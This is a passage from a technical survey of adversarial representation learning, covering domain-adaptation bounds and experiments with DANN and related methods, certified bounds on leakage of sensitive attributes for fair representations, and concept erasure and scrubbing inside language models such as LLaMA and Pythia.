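Some newer bounds use a smaller set of comparisons. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) deals with classifiers that must also withstand small changes to their inputs. Its discrepancy compares the current label classifier with every other classifier in the same hypothesis class, so the adversary is a second label classifier.

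### Measuring the difference between domains

Computing $d$ exactly is usually infeasible. A common substitute is the proxy A-distance, which Ganin and colleagues measure much as other researchers test for leakage. They mix representations from both domains, train linear support vector machines on half of them to predict the domain, and test on the other half. If the lowest error is $\varepsilon$, the distance is

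$$2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The proxy distance is 0 when the attacker guesses at random, 1.6 when its error is 10% and 2 when it is always right. For domains of equal size, a Bayes-optimal attacker has an error of $(1 - D)/2$, where $D$ is the statistical distance, so the proxy distance would be $2D$. A linear attacker generally gives a lower figure and can miss disagreements between two classifiers.

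Ganin and colleagues used this measure to test DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a network trained with gradient reversal against a domain adversary. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative after training on 2,000 labelled reviews of one kind of product and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another, the target. DANN brought the domains closer together than an ordinary network did, but its average target accuracy over the 12 pairs of products was only 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

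mSDA learns a representation by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. The domains were further apart in this representation than in the raw data, yet the ordinary network's average accuracy rose to 80.3%. Training DANN on the mSDA representation reduced the distance and raised accuracy to 81.3%.

This is consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the target error can be, and mSDA may have reduced $e^*$. But it makes the proxy distance a poor guide for choosing between representations. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also warn that estimates of how well domains match become unreliable when target data are scarce.

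### Perfect invariance with the wrong labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which perfectly hiding the domain ruins the classifier. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every input in both domains correctly.

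If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and even a Bayes-optimal adversary can't tell them apart. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of this interval, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. At each point, every classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The bound still holds because the encoder has raised $e^*$ from 0 to 1, which the developer can't detect without target labels.

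In this example, the two labels are equally common in both domains. When label frequencies differ between domains, perfect invariance causes errors whatever the encoder does. Suppose half of the source images and 90% of the target images show cats, and the rest show dogs. If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must predict "cat" equally often in both. If it predicts "cat" for a fraction $q$ of images, its source error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|0.9 - q|$. The two errors add up to at least 40%, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source is wrong about at least 40% of the target images.

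More generally, the errors add up to at least $0.4 - D$, because no classifier's rate of "cat" answers can differ between the domains by more than $D$. The same fact limits the demographic parity gap in fairness. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distance. It is looser in this example and shows only that the errors add up to at least about 7%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which seek invariance while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

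In the cat example, a representation that contains only the correct answer would be ideal for the task, but an adversary who guesses "target" for cats and "source" for dogs would be right 70% of the time on equally large domains. So an adversary at chance would be a bad sign. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (2022) therefore aims only for each representation in one domain to lie close to some that occur in the other, even if the frequencies differ. The cat-or-dog representation meets this condition.

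Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to the difference in label frequencies. Unstable training could produce a similar curve, but they saw the same pattern on datasets they had unbalanced on purpose.

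### An encoder flexible enough to match anything

In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues show that the adversary does little to constrain a very flexible encoder when no input could come from both domains. Such an encoder can detect each input's domain and process the two domains separately.

Suppose half of the source images show cats, and the encoder gives every source cat a 1 and every source dog a 0. To hide the domain, it must also give a 1 to half of the target images, but it can choose any half. If the target consists of two cats and two dogs, there are six ways to choose which two images get a 1. One gets every image right, one gets every image wrong, and four get half of them right. Even an unlimited adversary would do no better than chance at telling the domains apart in all six cases.

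Applying the bound to the encoder and classifier together doesn't help, because two such networks can agree on every source image and disagree on every target image. Then $d$ is again 2 and the bound is vacuous. Shu and colleagues suggest that real encoders succeed because their limited capacity and gradient training favour better solutions, but they leave this as an open theoretical question.

Signs of the problem appeared when DANN was trained to transfer from handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The adversary was placed at different depths in the network, and a logistic regression measured the remaining domain difference.

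| Layers after the representation | Measured domain difference | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |

When more of the network belonged to the encoder, the network could hide the domain almost completely and still classify the source well, but target accuracy fell. Without adaptation, the network scored 40.9% on this task. The logistic regression may have missed some nonlinear differences, so the last rows don't prove invariance, but they show that a domain attacker's failure is a poor predictor of target accuracy.

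Shu and colleagues' remedy, VADA, adds a penalty for uncertain predictions on target images and another for predictions that change when an image changes slightly. Both penalties rely on the assumption that images form clusters and that each cluster belongs to one class. With five layers after the representation, VADA raised target accuracy from 57.9% to 73.3%.

Some of VADA's gains came without a domain adversary. Shu and colleagues set the adversary's weight to zero when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two sets of object photographs, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose from 63.6% to 73.5%. They also set it to zero for recognising people's activities from Wi-Fi signals in a new room. VADA reached 53.0% on that task, compared with 38.0% for DANN and 35.7% without adaptation. But they chose these settings using 1,000 labelled target examples, which a developer may not have.

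### Learned adversaries and computed distances

Ganin and colleagues chose the size of DANN's image adversaries more or less arbitrarily, as they acknowledge, but planned its influence on the encoder. After a fraction $p$ of training, the weight on the reversed gradient is

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1.$$

This weight starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. The adversary trains at full speed from the beginning, so it has time to improve before the encoder responds strongly to it.

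For the Amazon reviews they instead chose a fixed weight by reverse validation, which doesn't use target labels. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label the target data, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested the second one on source examples with known labels. This test may not catch every failure, because in Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, the second classifier would reverse them back and pass.

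Other methods compute a distance between the domains and need no learned adversary. One such distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between average kernel features, which LEOPARD also minimises.

Covariance matching compares how the numbers in $z$ vary together. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*, point out that methods that match chosen statistics ignore any other differences between the domains. Suppose a one-number representation is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source. In the target, it is 0 with probability 3/4, −2 with probability 1/8, and 2 with probability 1/8. Both domains have mean 0 and variance 1, so covariance matching finds no difference, even though they have no values in common.

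Shu and colleagues collected published accuracies for MMD and DANN and also trained their own DANN. Their version standardises the colours of each image and alternates between updating the encoder and the adversary.

| Source and target | MMD, published | DANN, published | No adaptation, standardised | DANN, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST on photo backgrounds | 76.9% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 94.6% |
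| SVHN to MNIST | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.4% | 68.3% |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 88.0% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 91.1% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 97.5% |

The published results don't clearly favour either approach. In the first row, the two versions of DANN differ by more than 13 points, much more than DANN and MMD do, so implementation probably matters more here than the choice of method. In the SVHN to MNIST row, adding the adversary lowered Shu and colleagues' result by 14 points.

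### Replacing the adversary with its dual

Usman, Saenko and Kulis (2017), in *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance*, keep a logistic adversary but remove the min-max problem. The adversary maximises its log-likelihood minus a ridge penalty $\gamma\lVert w \rVert^2/2$. A standard result in optimisation, called duality, turns this maximum into a minimum over one weight $\alpha_i$ per example, between 0 and 1:

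$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left\lVert \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i z_i - \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j z_j \right\rVert^2 + \sum_i \left[\alpha_i \log \alpha_i + (1-\alpha_i)\log(1-\alpha_i)\right].$$

The weights must have the same total in both domains. At the optimum, $\alpha_i$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to the wrong domain for example $i$, so the examples it classifies worst get the most weight. If all the weights are equal, the expression is a constant plus the squared distance between the domains' averages, which is a simple form of MMD.

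The encoder and the weights now minimise the same expression. If one source example is at $t$ and one target example is at $-t$, both with weight $\alpha$, the expression's slope in $t$ is $4\alpha^2 t/\gamma$, which has the same sign as $t$. Small steps therefore move $t$ towards zero even if $\alpha$ is out of date, whereas an adversary with an outdated $w$ can push $t$ past zero and start the rotation. The slope is zero at $t = 0$, so the examples stay together there. *The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses adversaries that compare pairs of examples to seek the same property, because an ordinary adversary that isn't optimal can separate domains that already match.

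A partly trained adversary underestimates leakage. With the dual, stopping early instead overestimates what this class of adversary can detect on the training data, because any allowed set of weights gives a value at least as high as the best adversary's score. Usman and colleagues enforced the conditions on the weights only approximately, so their training values don't strictly have this guarantee.

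One experiment compared four methods on the transfer from SVHN to MNIST, limiting all of them to linear adversaries and trying many learning rates and penalties. It counted the runs that, after 40 epochs, were more accurate on MNIST than a network without adaptation.

| Method | Runs that beat no adaptation |
|---|---|
| Dual of the logistic adversary | 52.3% |
| Wasserstein adversary | 21.5% |
| MMD | 17.1% |
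| Logistic adversary with swapped labels | 6.9% |

The dual was much less sensitive to its settings, though it still failed to help in almost half of the runs. Avoiding a min-max problem can't fully explain the dual's advantage, because MMD avoids one too and did worse than the Wasserstein adversary. The percentages depend on which settings Usman and colleagues included. They trained the weights by gradient steps, so the experiment supports changing the form of the problem but isn't evidence that solving the adversary exactly helps.

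### Weakening the adversary, or reusing the classifier

*A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* (Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence about adversary strength. The researchers used a technique that guides a network toward weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. At each step, the technique moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

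Smoothing the label classifier's loss raised target accuracy, by an average of 3.1 points with a vision transformer as the encoder. Smoothing the adversary's loss made the adversary worse at identifying the domain, and target accuracy fell. In the transfer from artworks to clip art, stronger smoothing led to lower target accuracy.

Smoothing changed how the adversary trained but not which functions it could represent, so the result suggests that closing the optimisation gap improves adaptation, at least for this kind of network. Rangwani and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single adversary step. The theorem puts an upper limit on how much more of the domain difference an ordinary step can find than a smoothed one, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary step finds more, so the evidence is mainly experimental.

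Kaloga and Kodrasi tested an adversary matched to the label classifier. They used DALN, a method from earlier work on images in which the label classifier also serves as the domain adversary. The classifier learns to classify source recordings and to make its predictions on the two domains differ, while the encoder learns to make those predictions similar.

DALN measures this difference with the nuclear norm of a batch of predictions, which is the sum of the prediction matrix's singular values. For two recordings and two classes, the norm is 2 if the classifier confidently puts the recordings in different classes, 1.41 if it confidently puts both in the same class, and 1 if it gives each class a 50% probability for both recordings. The encoder therefore learns to make target predictions as confident and varied as source predictions.

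The comparison covered emotion recognition and the detection of Parkinson's disease from speech. It included CDAN, a version of DANN whose adversary also receives the label classifier's predictions. The table shows the average change in percentage points relative to a network without adaptation. For emotions, the measure is the share of each emotion's examples that the network recognises, averaged across emotions, and for Parkinson's disease it is accuracy per speaker.

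| Change of domain | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, between English datasets | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotion, between languages | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotion, added noise | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Parkinson's disease, added noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

In adaptation between languages, DANN lowered the score in 10 of 12 cases. DALN's advantage over DANN was statistically significant in every setting except emotion recognition with noise. Its advantage over CDAN was significant for adaptation between languages and for Parkinson's disease. Kaloga and Kodrasi call the tests exploratory because many comparisons share datasets or speakers.

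These results are consistent with matching the adversary to the label classifier, as the bound implies we should, but they don't isolate the effect of matching. DALN also encourages confident predictions on the target, much as VADA does. This could also explain the results, since VADA improved accuracy even without a domain adversary. Training a separate, larger adversary with DALN's objective would help distinguish the two explanations.

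## Can leakage be bounded against every attacker?

In domain adaptation, the developer knows which classifier will use the representation. Someone who publishes a representation doesn't, so they need a limit that holds for every classifier. The statistical distance $D$ between the two groups' distributions of the representation $z$ would provide one, because no attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds $(1+D)/2$ and no classifier's parity gap exceeds $D$. But computing $D$ requires knowing how likely each $z$ is in each group. An ordinary network can send many inputs to the same $z$, so these probabilities are infeasible to compute even when the probability of every input is known exactly.

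A certificate is an upper bound that the owner can calculate from data, either on $D$ or on something that $D$ controls. Some methods restrict the encoder so that $D$ can be calculated. Others bound $D$ indirectly, or train an adversary and assume it is optimal.

### Encoders with a known density

Balunović and colleagues give men and women separate encoders, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and make each one invertible. Exactly one possible man's record and one possible woman's record then lead to any given $z$, and the density of $z$ in group $a$ follows from the density of the inputs:

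$$p_{Z_a}(z) = p_a\left(f_a^{-1}(z)\right)\left|\det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for the change in density when an encoder stretches or compresses its inputs. Suppose men's inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and women's lie evenly between 0 and 2 with a density of 0.5. If the men's encoder changes nothing and the women's divides by 2, both groups have density 1 between 0 and 1, and $D = 0$. If the women's encoder divides by 1.6 instead, their encoded values lie between 0 and 1.25 with density 0.8. The optimal adversary guesses the group with the higher density, which is "man" up to 1 and "woman" above. It classifies every man and a fifth of the women correctly, which gives $D = 0.2$ and a balanced accuracy of 60%.

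A single one-to-one encoder would preserve everything the record reveals about gender. Using two encoders, one for each gender, avoids this because a man and a woman with different records can receive the same $z$. But the owner has to know each person's gender to choose the right encoder.

The encoders are normalizing flows, networks built from invertible layers whose determinants are easy to calculate. One training step goes as follows.

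1. The program draws a batch of men and a batch of women from the two input densities and encodes them.
2. For each $z$, it computes the log-density under the person's own group minus the log-density under the other group.
3. It averages these differences within each batch and adds the two averages.
4. It multiplies the sum by $\gamma$, adds the task loss times $1-\gamma$, and takes a gradient step on both encoders and the task predictor.

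The two averages estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the groups, and $D^2$ is at most a quarter of their sum. Training needs this substitute because the optimal adversary's yes-or-no answers have no useful gradient.

To calculate the certificate, the program draws $n$ new people from each group and counts how often the optimal adversary guesses "woman" in each. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. It guarantees that $D$ exceeds the counted difference by at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, if

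$$n \ge -\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}{2}.$$

For 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 3,500 people per group, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 87,000. These can be artificial people drawn from a density model, so a small margin is easy to achieve.

The main difficulty is that the limit relies on estimated densities. If each group's estimated density is within a statistical distance $e$ of the true one, the true $D$ can be up to $2e$ higher than the calculated one. On Adult, the calculated limit on an attacker's balanced accuracy was 61.12%, which corresponds to $D = 0.222$. If both densities were off by 0.05, the true limit could be as high as 66.1%. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often intractable to compute. Their training data contains about 7,900 women, while the columns they use allow more than 300,000 different records, so the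 density estimates depend mostly on the model rather than on counts of records.

They also trained attackers on real records, and the one on Adult reached 59.56%, below the limit. This result supports the density estimates, but it again relies on an attacker's failure, a kind of evidence the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

For Adult, the encoder matches records between groups instead of using a neural network. With a finite list of possible records, the best invertible encoders sort each group's records by how common they are and match them rank by rank. In the earlier three-valued example, the women's probabilities are the men's in reverse order, so swapping "low" and "high" for women makes the groups identical. But if low values indicate repayment, the swap gives "low" opposite meanings for men and women. Balunović and colleagues therefore use a second matching that pairs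 only records with the same predicted label, and choose randomly between the two, with odds that set the trade-off between leakage and accuracy. Task accuracy on Adult was 84.43%, compared with about 86% for the adversarially trained encoders they attacked.

### Counting people in cells

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid density estimation by limiting the encoder to $k$ possible outputs, called cells. The best attacker's balanced accuracy is then a sum over cells:

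$$\frac{1+D}{2} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(z_i)\,\max\left(\frac{P(\text{man}\mid z_i)}{2P(\text{man})},\; \frac{P(\text{woman}\mid z_i)}{2P(\text{woman})}\right).$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a proportion, so exact confidence limits can be computed for it. The method computes limits for the overall shares of men and women from the training records, and for the two terms inside each maximum from a second set of records. It then averages the per-cell limits over a third set and adds a Hoeffding margin. Together, the three steps have at most a 5% chance of error.

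The next table applies this to the three-valued example, assuming for simplicity that men and women are known to be equally common and that the sample proportions match the true ones.

| | 1,000 people in each of the last two sets | 100,000 people in each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group's share, low or high cell | at most 77.2% | at most 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Larger group's share, middle cell | at most 57.3% | at most 50.7% | 50% |
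| Best attacker's balanced accuracy | at most 72.3% | at most 65.7% | 65% |
| Largest parity gap | at most 45 points | at most 31 points | 30 points |

More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each. With 1,000 people spread over 100 cells, five men and five women in each, the certificate would be 87 points even though the sample shows no leakage.

The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of yes-or-no questions about their records. For a group of people in which a fraction $p$ has some property, $2p(1-p)$ measures how mixed the group is. With $G_y$ for the mixture of task labels and $G_s$ for the mixture of genders, the tree chooses questions that minimise

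$$(1-\gamma)\,G_y + \gamma\,(0.5 - G_s).$$

It therefore looks for cells in which people have similar incomes but both genders are well represented. One tree for US census data had six cells, including one for university graduates aged 25 or over who worked in science, business or management. A classifier built on this tree was 75.1% accurate, with a parity gap of half a percentage point.

On the Heritage Health data, where the attribute was whether a patient is over 60, a classifier trained on one representation had 79.3% task accuracy and a measured fairness gap of 26.2 points. The certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below the bound, but some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier.

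The certificate holds for any later classifier and any data distribution, provided the records are independent draws from the population in which people will use the representation. The 95% confidence applies only to a single encoder chosen in advance. If an owner computes certificates for many encoders on the same records and publishes the encoder with the lowest one, the confidence in that certificate is below 95% unless the calculation accounts for the number of encoders tried.

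### Limiting mutual information

The mutual information $I(z;s)$ is the entropy of $s$ minus the Bayes-optimal log loss. For a yes-or-no attribute it lies between 0 and 0.693. Gupta and colleagues prove that when it is small, the parity gap of every classifier is small too. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each group's distribution of $z$ and the whole population's, and a KL divergence can't be small when the distance is large. For groups of equal size, this gives

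$$D \le \sqrt{2\,I(z;s)}.$$

In the three-valued example, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.627 = 0.066, so $D$ is at most about 0.36. The best attacker's accuracy is therefore at most 68%, not far above the true 65%. The published theorem gives a much weaker limit of 73 points on the parity gap, because one step of the proof bounds the gap by $2D$ even though $D$ is also a valid bound.

Unfortunately, nobody knows $I(z;s)$ for a real encoder. A trained adversary's log loss gives only a lower estimate of it. For an upper estimate, Gupta and colleagues add noise to $z$ and use the identity

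$$I(z;s) = I(z;x) - I(z;x\mid s),$$

where $x$ is the person's record. The last term is the information that distinguishes people of the same gender. An upper limit on $I(z;s)$ requires an overestimate of $I(z;x)$ and an underestimate of $I(z;x\mid s)$. For the underestimate, a network has to match a record to its own representation among $M$ representations of people of the same gender. The result of this test can never exceed $\log M$, which is 4.6 for 100 candidates. Suppose $z$ carries 8 units of information about the record, none of it about gender. The upper estimate of $I(z;s)$ is then at least 3.4, when the largest possible value is 0.693, so it certifies nothing.

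The estimate works well as a training objective. On the earlier measure of trade-offs between accuracy and parity, where 1 is ideal, the method scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Heritage Health, while the best competing method scored 0.251 and 0.202. But Gupta and colleagues got these results by subtracting the last term twice, because that performed better. The quantity they minimised is therefore no longer an upper limit on leakage.

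Luo and colleagues tried to turn mutual information into a certificate. They used an upper estimate that counts all the information $z$ carries about the record, whether or not it concerns gender. To certify a parity gap of 20 points on Adult, the published theorem requires that estimate to be at most 0.0044 (about 0.018 without the lost factor of two), less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss. The encoder met this limit, but its parity gap was close to zero and it predicted income poorly.

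### A trained adversary in place of the optimal one

For their main method, Luo and colleagues instead measure an adversary's parity gap on records set aside for the purpose. They first prove that for a yes-or-no prediction $\hat y$ and attribute $s$,

$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{Cov}(\hat y, s)|}{\text{Var}(s)}.$$

To see why, let $p$ be the fraction of people with $s = 1$, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the rates of positive predictions in the two groups. Then

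$$\text{Cov}(\hat y, s) = p a_1 - p\left(p a_1 + (1-p)a_0\right) = p(1-p)(a_1 - a_0),$$

and the variance of $s$ is $p(1-p)$. The optimal adversary is therefore the classifier whose answers have the largest covariance with gender, positive or negative. This target doesn't favour the larger group. In practice, however, Luo and colleagues train the adversary to predict $s$ in the usual way, by gradient steps. When groups differ in size, that can produce a different classifier, as in the earlier case where an adversary answered "majority" for everyone.

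The fairness test pairs men with women from the held-out records. For each pair, it subtracts the adversary's answer for the woman from its answer for the man, which gives −1, 0 or 1. It then computes a Student's t interval for the average difference, and the certificate is the end of the interval further from zero. Suppose there are 800 pairs, roughly the number available in the Adult dataset, and the adversary answers "yes" for 30% of men and 26% of women. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the encoder passes if the user's limit is 8 points and fails if it is 7.

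Strictly, this interval covers the parity gap of one adversary, $\Delta(a)$. The quantity the user cares about is

$$D = \Delta(a) + \left(D - \Delta(a)\right),$$

and the records set aside provide no limit on the last term. If the adversary finds only half of the largest possible gap, a certificate of 8 points is compatible with a gap of 16. In the three-valued example, an adversary that only tests for the middle value has no parity gap at all. With enough data, the encoder passes at any positive limit, although a later classifier can have a gap of 30 points. Collecting more records only makes the test more confident about the wrong adversary.

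Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by training the final adversary separately, after fixing the encoder, so the adversary doesn't have to keep up with a changing encoder. But it learns from the same records that were used to train the encoder to hide gender, and a buyer may have new ones. They also tested only neural networks trained by gradient steps as attackers. The parity gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs. This is good evidence about similar attackers but weaker evidence about support vector machines or nearest neighbours, which found leaks that networks missed in other studies.

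### Bounding the weakness of the adversary

*Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features* (2025) starts from an adversary in a restricted class and calculates how much better any attacker could do. The result is a lower limit on every attacker's squared error.

Let $\hat h$ be the function in the class with the lowest squared error on $n$ records, and $h^*$ the one with the lowest error in the population. On the records, the error of $\hat h$ can't exceed that of $h^*$. Since $h^*$ is a single fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it however large the class is. With 10,000 records and squared errors between 0 and 1, the error of $h^*$ on the records exceeds its population error by at most about 0.012, with 95% confidence. If least squares has an error of 0.200 on the records, then at the same confidence the best linear adversary has an error of at least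 0.188 in the population.

This argument needs an exact solver, because a partly trained adversary can have a higher error on the records than $h^*$, and the calculated limit could then be false. With least squares, the formula removes the optimisation gap and the margin accounts for the sampling gap. The class gap needs a separate allowance, which the paper derives for features with added noise, since noise blurs the fine patterns that a restricted class would miss.

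The 2026 erasure methods don't offer a comparable bound on leakage. Akbari and colleagues measure leakage with attackers, and Simai and colleagues prove their guarantee for exact independence, which a finite sample can't establish.

### What the certificates cost

| Method | What has to be true, besides independent records | Restriction on the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flows | The density estimates have a known, small error | Invertible, one encoder per group |
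| FARE | Nothing more | A limited number of cells |
| Mutual information | The estimate really is an upper limit | Noisy representations |
| Luo and colleagues | The trained adversary is optimal | None |

To make the densities easier for normalizing flows to estimate, Balunović and colleagues dropped many features. This lowered a network's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% on Heritage Health and from 85.0% to 84.4% on Adult, before the flows removed any information. Hiding the attribute can then lower accuracy much more if the attribute is closely related to the task. On data about US communities, they predicted whether violent crime was above the median while hiding racial composition. Reducing $D$ from 1.00 to 0.53 lowered accuracy only from 85% to 83%, but at $D = 0.23$ accuracy was 69%, and an attacker could still be right up to 61.5% of the time.

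FARE takes seconds to train, and its most accurate representations came within 1.5 points of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the raw data. The loss of accuracy was often larger on new tasks. For one medical condition, with the measured parity gap limited to 20 points, FARE reached 69.8% accuracy and the flow method 75.0%. FARE's certificate in that case was 48 points, more than twice the limit on the measured gap. Certificates were tighter on the census data for the whole US, with 1.4 million training records, than on the data for California alone, with 166,000.

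Luo and colleagues found FARE's certificates several times larger than the limits they wanted, and their own method tended to predict better at the same limit. But FARE's certificate covers every classifier, while the Luo certificate does so only if the adversary is optimal, so some of its extra tightness comes from that assumption. Strict limits also hurt their method's predictions. On Adult, with a limit of 3.5 points and 99% confidence, the best encoders that passed gave a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner with probability 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

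### Attackers who know more than the representation

All these certificates cover attackers who see only $z$. An attacker who also knows something else about a person may recover gender even when $D = 0$. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and $z$ is a single "yes" or "no". It is "yes" for two thirds of the high-earning men, all the high-earning women and one in nine of the other women, and "no" for everyone else. That makes 20% of each gender a "yes", so $z$ alone reveals nothing about gender. But an attacker who also knows income can tell that a high earner with a "no" is a man and a low earner with a "yes" is a woman.

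*Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains that this leakage is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are related. If $z$ is independent of gender but informative about income, it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the person's income. Jovanović and colleagues can measure this leakage by running their count separately for each income label. But if $z$ is useful, the certificates for attackers who know the income and attackers who don't can't both be zero.

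## What changes when the representation is inside a language model?

So far the encoder has produced one list of numbers, $z$, which its owner could test and release. A language model instead computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and its attention steps pass information between tokens. Erasing an attribute from one list leaves the others unchanged, and later layers can compute the attribute again.

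Suppose one token's representation contains the two random signs from the earlier example, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the attribute is their product $s$, which a linear eraser can't remove. The next layer can compute $|a_1 + a_2|$ with two ReLU units. The result is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives $s$. A linear classifier can therefore recover $s$ from this layer, even though it couldn't from the previous one.

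If $a_1$ is on one token and $a_2$ is on another, even a Bayes-optimal adversary that sees only one token at a time would be at chance, but a single attention step can combine the two signs. A guarantee of independence therefore has to cover all the token positions of a layer jointly. If it does, later layers can't restore the attribute, because those positions are their only input.

Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it further. A few training steps may bring the attribute back, even if no attacker could find it in the representations beforehand.

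### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. Erasing it before layer 8 changed the model's word predictions only mildly, and erasing it at layer 11 changed them most. The paper concludes that part of speech matters mainly at layer 11. But later layers may have recomputed part of speech after an early erasure, which would produce the same pattern.

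Concept scrubbing, introduced in the same paper, erases the attribute at every layer. It fits the erasers in order:

1. Run a sample of labelled text up to the input of the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE's formula to these representations and apply it to them.
3. Run the erased representations through the layer, which gives the input to the next one.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the representations in all later layers. An eraser fitted to the original model would equalise averages that the scrubbed model no longer has.

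The experiment removed part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and as many to test them. As a control, it erased a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at each layer. The table shows results for five of the models. The scores are the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
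|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older linear eraser that ignores correlations between the numbers in a representation. It does more damage than LEACE in every model, although both remove the linear information about part of speech.

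Random erasure does almost no harm, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. I think this control is weaker than it looks, because a random subspace of 17 dimensions (the number LEACE removed from BERT) contains on average only 0.4% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional representation, the size LLaMA 7B uses. Erasing some other well-represented but irrelevant attribute would be a harder test. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models also predict text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make their predictions that bad, so scrubbing must have disrupted other computations too.

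These scores measure how much the model's predictions worsen, not what an attacker could recover. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) did test a scrubbed encoder with a new classifier at its final layer, but the classifier was linear, so it could not have found the kind of information that LEACE leaves behind.

*LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training, but warns that the model might then learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly, which would defeat the scrubbing. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn, while every quadratic eraser it tried sometimes backfired. Making a feature harder to learn is a much weaker result than removing it.

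### Training the model against an adversary

The learned approach changes the model's weights instead of inserting erasers between its layers. It grew out of work on image classifiers. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces SURE, which adapts DANN to make a trained classifier forget some of its training images. A two-layer adversary learns to distinguish the images to be forgotten from similar images the classifier never saw, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make the two sets indistinguishable. Ordinary training on the remaining images preserves accuracy.

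Matching the two groups is the right goal here because a classifier that had never seen the forgotten images would treat them like any other new images. Hiding the difference therefore needn't remove anything useful.

The reference was a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. At the best epoch of each run, SURE's accuracy on those images differed from the retrained classifier's by 1.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for L1Sparse. L1Sparse fine-tunes with a penalty on the weights and has no adversary. Averaged over the best five epochs, the differences were 2.5 points for SURE and 3.0 for L1Sparse, so SURE's advantage is small.

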